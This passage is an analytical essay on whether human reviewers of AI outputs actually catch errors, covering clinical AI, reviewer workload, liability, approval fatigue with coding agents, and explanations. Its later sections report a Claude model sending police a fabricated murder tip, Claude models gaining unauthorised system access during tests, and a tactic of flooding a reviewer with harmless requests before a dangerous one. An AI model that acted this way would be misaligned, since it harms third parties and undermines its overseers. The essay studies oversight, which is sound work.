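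In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) take the opposite view, that clinical judgement should stay at the centre of diagnosis. One of their arguments is that a model trained on populations can't provide certainty about an individual. If a pneumonia detector flags an X-ray, the doctor can't tell from its average accuracy whether that flag is false. But a radiologist's opinion can't provide certainty either, so the argument doesn't show that adding a radiologist reduces errors.

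Their argument about rare cases is better. They expect AI tools to perform reliably on common conditions and to fail on atypical ones that were scarce in the training data. A high average test score could conceal those failures, and a random audit would include few of them. In such cases, a clinician who notices that a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern could add real protection. It is again necessary to measure whether clinicians do notice, and the mammography results are not encouraging.

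Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies also object to portraying AI as smarter than physicians, because they think it diminishes physicians' expertise. It may do so, but that has no bearing on whether physicians or AI make more errors at a given task.

Risk assessors can use one point from Price without settling the whole dispute. If reviewers can't recognise a system's errors, the assessment should give the system's own error rate and not assume that review lowers it. The organisation may still want a doctor involved, for instance to explain the result to the patient or because the law requires it. Sometimes it may do better to have the reviewers carry out audits instead.

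### Skills that fade

Toma and Yusupov also worry that clinicians who leave routine cases to AI will lose the expertise they need for difficult ones. Bainbridge made much the same point about process operators in 1983. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, which Sánchez reviews, provides some direct evidence from medicine.

The study took place at four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a relative drop of about a fifth.

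The study can't establish that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, though that is the obvious explanation. The procedures weren't randomised, so patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. Seasonal changes could also explain the result. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but three months at four centres can't show whether such a loss lasts or happens in other fields.

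Even if the loss is real, hospitals may still be better off with the AI. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they had AI support and 40.4% when they did not. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, and it may matter when the AI misses something, because the doctor is then the only safeguard.

For a risk assessment, this mainly means that a catch rate can go out of date. An organisation that tests its reviewers before launch is testing people who have recently done the task themselves. Two years later, some of them may be out of practice, and new recruits may never have done the task without AI. If the organisation still wants to count the review as a safeguard, it should repeat both the test with wrong outputs and the unaided test.

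### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who thinks an output is wrong may still approve it because overruling the system is personally risky. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the person closest to an automated system is often blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person takes the impact and the technology is protected.

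In medicine, too, researchers at Johns Hopkins University say that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls how the technology is used (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators.

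In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how disagreeing with an AI could affect a radiologist in court. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to Bettelheim. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

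In all of these versions the radiologist was wrong. That makes sense for a study of lawsuits, since a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm has harmed nobody. The legal risk is therefore lopsided. A radiologist who overrules an AI's warning may be sued if the warning was right, while one who goes along with a false warning usually causes an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the study's authors, believes that the cost of disagreeing is "too high" for radiologists.

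The pressure should therefore mainly reduce how often reviewers catch false alarms. A radiologist who finds a cancer that the AI overlooked runs no comparable risk. So liability is a greater concern for a tool whose errors lead to needless biopsies than for one that mainly misses tumours.

This is still partly guesswork. The participants read a written summary, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The researchers also measured the public's opinions, not radiologists' behavior. According to Sánchez, nobody has directly tested the hypothesis that AI leads doctors to order more defensive tests.

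The researchers found that participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning about a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

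The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so this result is about blame, not accuracy. A hospital that wants its doctors to overrule the AI when they have good reason could adopt the second arrangement, if they have time for two readings. It could also publish the tool's local error rates, so that people don't assume the tool was right whenever a doctor disagrees with it.

The AMA would prefer to change who pays. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that its new liability framework targets indemnification clauses, which can pass the cost of a claim from one party to another. In November the AMA also called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. If such laws protected doctors only when they followed the AI, disagreeing with it would look even riskier by comparison. A law that also covered reasonable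 decisions to overrule the AI would avoid this.

Sánchez notes that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received the first claims in which AI may be a factor. He passes on the advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. A doctor who follows this advice has to justify agreement as well as disagreement, so accepting the output no longer saves paperwork.

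Employers can also discourage disagreement without the threat of a lawsuit, as Robodebt's managers did by prioritizing the number of cases processed. An assessor who suspects this should check how many extra steps an override takes, whether managers compare reviewers' override rates, and what happened to the last few people who overruled the system and turned out to be wrong.

An organisation can check whether reviewers miss errors because they know too little or because they are afraid to disagree by testing the same reviewers twice with outputs of similar difficulty, once anonymously and once under normal conditions with their names attached. If they catch 80% of the errors in the anonymous test and 50% in the other, they know enough to do better. The organisation then needs to change how it treats people who disagree with the system, and more training would probably waste money.

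### Information that doesn't come from the system

Reviewers who know their subject and feel free to object still need something to compare the output with. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI support has worked better in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look there and decide whether anything is present. A language model gives a fluent conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. His hypothesis fits the results for senior radiology residents, who could see that the AI's risk estimate didn't match the written findings in front of them. If a faulty AI had also written the findings, they might have had no way to notice the error.

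The AI's own explanation is not an independent source. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. Experts might do better, because they can compare an explanation with what they already know. But many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping anyone to spot errors. Some tools that support reviewers do provide separate evidence, and an assessor should check whether the supplier's tool does.

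The same problem arises whenever an AI both recommends a decision and prepares the material used to review it. A caseworker may see a recommendation to refuse a benefit above an AI-written summary of the applicant's file. If the summary leaves out a medical certificate, the refusal looks correct, and even the best caseworker will approve it. Similarly, a programmer may approve an AI agent's change to shared code after reading only the agent's description of it, and any harmful line the description omits will go through.

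An assessor can check whether reviewers have enough information to judge the AI's output by taking a few real cases, hiding everything the AI produced and asking the reviewer to do the task with what remains on the screen. If nothing useful remains, the reviewer can judge only whether the output sounds plausible. The organisation should then expect reviewers to catch errors that look odd and miss the rest, unless it gives them the original file and a reason to open it.

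## Checking whether reviewers have the time

Reviewers need time to open the original file, and an assessor can work out from a staff rota whether they have it. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 AI-drafted discharge summaries a day, and its risk assessment says that a clinician checks every one. At 4 minutes each, the checks take 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours. If each reviewer spends 7 hours a day on checking, the hospital needs about 20 reviewers. If it has only 8, they can spend about 1.7 minutes on each summary.

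### Time available and time needed

The calculation works for any review step:

minutes per output = reviewers × hours of checking per day × 60 ÷ outputs per day

The assessor then compares the result with the time a competent check takes. The time needed just to read the summary is a lower limit. Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer can read about 400 words in 1.7 minutes. If a typical summary has 500 words, the 8 reviewers don't have time to finish reading it, let alone compare it with the patient's record.

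Checking a summary takes longer than reading it, and measurement is the best way to find out how much longer. The hospital can give experienced clinicians some summaries with known errors, let them work at their own pace, and record the time they take and the share of errors they catch. It should also plan for the slower clinicians, since a rota based on the average time leaves many of them without enough time.

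If the 8 reviewers keep spending 4 minutes on each summary, they check 840 a day and leave 1,160 unchecked. The hospital can't hold these back for long, so it will probably either send them out unchecked or expect the reviewers to speed up. If the hospital picks the 840 at random and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors in them, they stop about 34% of all errors. A quick look at all 2,000 is better only if it catches more than 34% of the errors, which the hospital can find out by testing its reviewers at the faster pace.

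Even 20 reviewers may not be enough, because the work doesn't arrive evenly. If 1,000 summaries come in between noon and 2 p.m., 20 reviewers can check 600 of them in that time. Checking the other 400 would take until 3:20 p.m. even if no more arrived, while patients wait to go home. The hospital would also need to employ about 33 people to have 20 on duty every day, if each works 220 days a year.

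### Attention over a long session

The figure of 7 hours holds only if people check as well at the end of the day as at the start. Experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, give reason to doubt that they do.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began this research during the Second World War, when the air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

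Unlike Mackworth's participants, clinicians who check summaries work at their own pace and make a decision about each document, so their attention may well decline more slowly. Mackworth's figures shouldn't go into a risk assessment for document review, but they are a good reason not to plan for 7 hours of unbroken checking. If the hospital limits each person to 5 hours of checking a day and gives them other work for the rest, it needs 27 reviewers instead of 20.

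### Errors that reviewers rarely see

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

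People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because those who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Wolfe's later experiments also found fewer false alarms when targets were rare, which suggests that people mainly become less willing to report a target, not less able to recognise one. A reviewer of a very accurate AI may likewise miss more errors but wrongly reject fewer correct outputs.

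Some of the misses may only be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested that people get used to pressing the "nothing there" key and press it too quickly. When participants could take back an answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth having, but it probably won't solve the problem.

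Professionals also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, missed 12%. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

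All these experiments used images, and rare mistakes in text might be easier or harder to find. But if the same thing happens with AI errors, a more accurate AI will lower the catch rate. To see what this would mean for the hospital, suppose its reviewers miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's first experiment:

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong summaries per day, out of 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
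| Catch rate | 84% | 70% |
| Errors caught per day | 168 | 14 |
| **Errors that get through per day** | **32** | **6** |

The reviewers catch a smaller share of the newer AI's errors, but patients are much safer. A falling catch rate is therefore not in itself a reason to keep a less accurate system.

A small improvement in the AI could still lead to more missed errors. If the error rate fell only from 10% to 8% and the catch rate dropped from 84% to 75%, reviewers would miss 40 errors a day instead of 32. The number of missed errors falls only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks.

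The hospital will also underestimate the errors that get through if it updates the AI's error rate in its risk assessment but keeps the old catch rate. It would expect about 3 a day, half the real number. The review step also becomes harder to justify to whoever pays for it, because each error caught takes 9.5 hours of checking with the newer AI, up from about 48 minutes with the older one. Managers who see reviewers finding almost nothing may employ fewer of them, which leaves less time for each summary and could lower the catch rate again.

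### Reviews that take seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (2023), describes an extreme case of reviewers spending almost no time on each decision. Software at the American health insurer Cigna compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for and flagged mismatches. A company doctor then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

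That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 4 minutes a claim, it would have been 20,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's explanation may justify using software to compare codes, a simple task that software does well. It doesn't show that the doctor was a safeguard, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The software followed fixed rules and was not a modern AI model, but that doesn't change how little time the doctors spent on each claim.

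Doctors and nurses have long faced another kind of repeated prompt, alerts that a drug they are prescribing may be unsafe. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. But Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined overrides in outpatient care in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* and judged about half of them appropriate.

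In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. Repeats of the same reminder also made them less likely to accept it. General workload had no clear effect, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that removing useless alerts may help more than reducing the number of patients each clinician sees.

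Clinicians who override alerts reject the software's output, whereas Cigna's doctors accepted it, but both took the quickest way to get on with their work. That usually means dismissing an alert, and it means approving an AI draft that comes with an "approve" button.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Coding agents need approval much more often than discharge letters do. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

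Most commands are harmless, so most approvals are probably right, and an approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them may prefer another approach, but it also seems likely that people read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command of the day.

Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of the testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

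This is one of the few tests of people facing a rare AI error at the end of a long run of harmless outputs. It can't separate the effects of rarity and fatigue, because there was no version in which dangerous commands were common. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

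Anthropic has an interest in the result because it used the study to support "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so having them review every command as well would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Auto mode did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for, it missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the 13.6%, provided that those reviews are few enough for people to take them seriously.

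Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

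According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of the active users of its command-line version have written a rule that approves certain commands automatically. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they are prompted about, and a quarter of dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts, they catch about 10% overall.

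The default also changed on 14 August 2026 for Anthropic's individual and team plans, where new sessions now start in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. A company that wrote "the developer approves every command" in its risk assessment should check whether that is still true.

### The case against constant approval

Mitchell and colleagues call the loss of attention over many prompts "approval fatigue". They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise an agent all day lose practice at the underlying task, much as Bainbridge's operators did, and understand less of what the agent is doing.

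They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever plans are short and confidently worded, training may produce agents whose plans are easier to approve but no safer. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. Anthropic's figures suggest that users have adapted, partly by switching the prompts off, which may be a sensible way for a developer to get work done but doesn't preserve the safeguard.

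Companies that sell AI agents have begun to make similar criticisms. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, on people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions. Brandwine said in June that they do well at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

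Amazon's preferred alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated checks limit what it can do, and a log shows on whose behalf it acted. An employee remains responsible for an agent's actions even if they didn't approve each one. As Hembree points out, Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this, because its customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve every step. Even so, Brandwine's description of fatigue fits the experimental evidence. But his solution depends on the permissions and automated checks to prevent outages, since knowing who is responsible doesn't prevent them.

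If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by treating review as a problem of allocating the attention of a person who gets tired. Each unnecessary request uses up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one. A risk assessment therefore shouldn't assume that doubling the number of approval prompts doubles a system's protection, or even improves it.

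### More code for the same reviewers

Agents also increase the amount of finished work that people have to check. In software, a colleague traditionally reads each pull request before it becomes part of the shared code. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests than teams with low use. Their pull requests were 154% larger on average and spent 91% longer in review.

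If both of the first two figures held for a single team, that team would have about five times as much changed code to read. The longer review times don't show that colleagues read the code more carefully, because a pull request can spend most of that time waiting for someone to open it. Faros AI also compared teams that had chosen to use AI to different degrees, so AI may not be the only cause of the difference.

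Some evidence suggests that the changes also contained more problems. In *State of AI vs Human Code Generation* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of about 10.8 issues in those written with AI, compared with about 6.5 in the others. CodeRabbit's own tool counted the issues, and the company benefits if people worry about AI-written code. Coding models have also improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have shrunk or disappeared.

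The volume of code to review has kept growing. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. If review hours stay the same, each pull request gets about 20% less time. Auto mode may well stop more dangerous commands than a person would, but it also gives people more finished code to check.

Amazon has dealt with this partly by adding reviewers, despite Brandwine's doubts about human approval. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company still introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Senior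 engineers have the expertise for these reviews, but there are fewer of them, so an assessor should do the same calculation for them as for the hospital's clinicians.

Reading the finished change may not be enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. A person who read the log from the start would have had a good chance of noticing, but the logs can be extremely long. The researchers left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass.

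Reading 200,000 characters at ordinary speed takes well over two hours, and logs full of code take longer. An AI model read the logs for this study and may sometimes have misjudged where a mistake began. Even so, an assessment that says "an engineer reviews the agent's log" should state how long a typical log is and how many logs each engineer receives.

### Reviews that come too late

Reviewers can have enough time for each case and still reach it weeks too late. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. In an automated test, Anthropic had asked it to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

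Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

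Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That appears to be right, but in this case the police website's spam filter stopped the tip, not Anthropic's review. The review came 81 days later, too late to help if detectives had questioned an innocent person in July. Requiring approval before the model submitted a form could have prevented the incident, if the reviewer had noticed that the tip was invented. After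 the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Another case took even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the model had internet access.

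Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. People spending 4 minutes on each transcript would have needed about 613,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 400 people. AI review was probably the only practical way to search so many records.

When review happens after the event, an assessor should ask how long it takes a person to see a harmful action and what could happen in the meantime. Review of an invoice may be able to wait if the company can cancel it next month, but a message to the police can't wait for review after it is sent.

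### Signs of overload in the records

An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded until something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure. But most software records when a person opened an output, what they decided and when, and an assessor can look for signs of overload in those records. Several of the following come from Mitchell and colleagues:

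| Record | Possible sign of overload | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening an output to deciding | Shorter than the time needed to read it | The reviewer had already read it elsewhere |
| Time spent on long or complex outputs | No longer than on short ones | The reviewer checks only one field, which is always the same size |
| Queue | Grows for hours, then empties within minutes | Extra staff came to help |
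| Approval rate | Close to 100%, or rising | The AI makes few errors, or has improved |
| Source files opened | Fewer over time, or no more when the stakes are high | The screen now shows the important facts |

Average review times can hide rushed reviews. Suppose a reviewer at the hospital spends 10 seconds on half of the summaries and 3 minutes 10 seconds on the rest. The average is 1.7 minutes, the same as for a reviewer who spends 1.7 minutes on every summary, but half of the summaries have had no real check. The assessor should ask for the average and also how many reviews took less time than it takes to read the summary.

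Records of the queue help to show when reviewers have too little time. If 400 summaries were waiting at 4 p.m. and none at 4:15, and the hospital had 20 reviewers on duty, each summary got about 45 seconds. The assessor can then check whether an unusual number of the errors that patients or family doctors later reported came from those 15 minutes.

An approval rate near 100% is the hardest sign to interpret, because a very accurate AI would also produce one. Comparing rejection rates at different times of day can help. An AI model doesn't normally become more accurate during the day, so if reviewers reject 6% of its outputs in their first hour and 2% in their last, and the cases are similar, the drop probably comes from the reviewers.

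Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to monitor staff for other purposes, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. If the hospital requires at least 2 minutes for each summary, some reviewers will open one, wait 2 minutes and approve it without reading it. Staff have less reason to do this if the hospital uses the records to decide how many reviewers it needs rather than to rank them.

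## Changing the review step so that more errors are caught

When reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation will usually try changing the review step before it hires more reviewers. The easiest change is to have the AI explain its answers, which needs no new staff and hardly alters the reviewer's routine.

### Showing the AI's explanation

A good explanation should let a reviewer see faulty reasoning and reject the answer based on it. For X-rays, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap colours the patient's shoulder, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis.

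In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how AI affected diagnoses by 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. In half of the cases with AI, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Heatmaps meant to explain the models' ratings revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

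| Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | AI without explanation | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 is not statistically significant. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but even the largest benefit compatible with the data, about 7 points, would not offset the harm from the biased model. Sarah Jabbour thought the problem was that clinicians need to understand what the explanation means. It is hard for a doctor to infer from colour over the bones that the AI is reacting to the patient's age.

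Smaller studies of doctors are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, a further gain too small to be significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses, and a simple explanation influenced them no more than the AI's suggestion alone. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. A supplier's survey in which users praise the explanations is therefore poor evidence that the explanations affect users' decisions.

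Explanations seem to help when they make checking the AI's output easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only then. A benefits tool that links each finding to the page of the file it came from is therefore promising, because a caseworker can open the page and check the finding against it.

Language models can explain their answers in prose, and the format of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a diagnosis with no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

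| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step argument helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. The last column doesn't really support this, since radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about equally often with and without the argument. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out many informative cases, and the advantage remained in another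 analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

The result for the list of five is more useful to an assessor. A list that long looks complete, so radiologists may have stopped considering anything that wasn't on it. An interface designer could easily have expected the alternatives to make people more critical instead.

Heatmaps add little to review time. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians took 17 seconds to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images without explanations and 20 seconds with them, and the difference was not significant. Written explanations add more time. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were about 126 words longer than its bare diagnoses, which is half a minute of extra reading at ordinary speed. For the hospital with 2,000 discharge summaries a day, explanations of that length would add nearly 18 hours of reading a day.

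### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

If reviewers don't think hard about explanations, an organisation can try to make them think before they see anything from the AI. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice under the name "cognitive forcing". Cognitive forcing takes place while the reviewer is making the decision, unlike a training course.

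In one study, researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others were given one of three forcing designs, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

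When the AI was wrong, participants who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with forcing and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works best.

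Across all the meals, however, participants did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%). Since forcing helped when the suggestions were wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when they were correct, by a rough calculation from about 72% to 67%. In signal detection terms, forcing may have made people more likely to reject suggestions without making them much better at telling good ones from bad.

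*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found the same pattern among 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful.

Later results are mixed, as we would expect if forcing works this way. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement. But answering first did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* also mentions a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased recommendations.

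*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, compared clinicians who consulted an AI first with clinicians who consulted it after thinking for themselves. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%. That difference was not significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is this accurate, clinicians who commit to an answer before consulting it stand to lose more by sticking to that answer.

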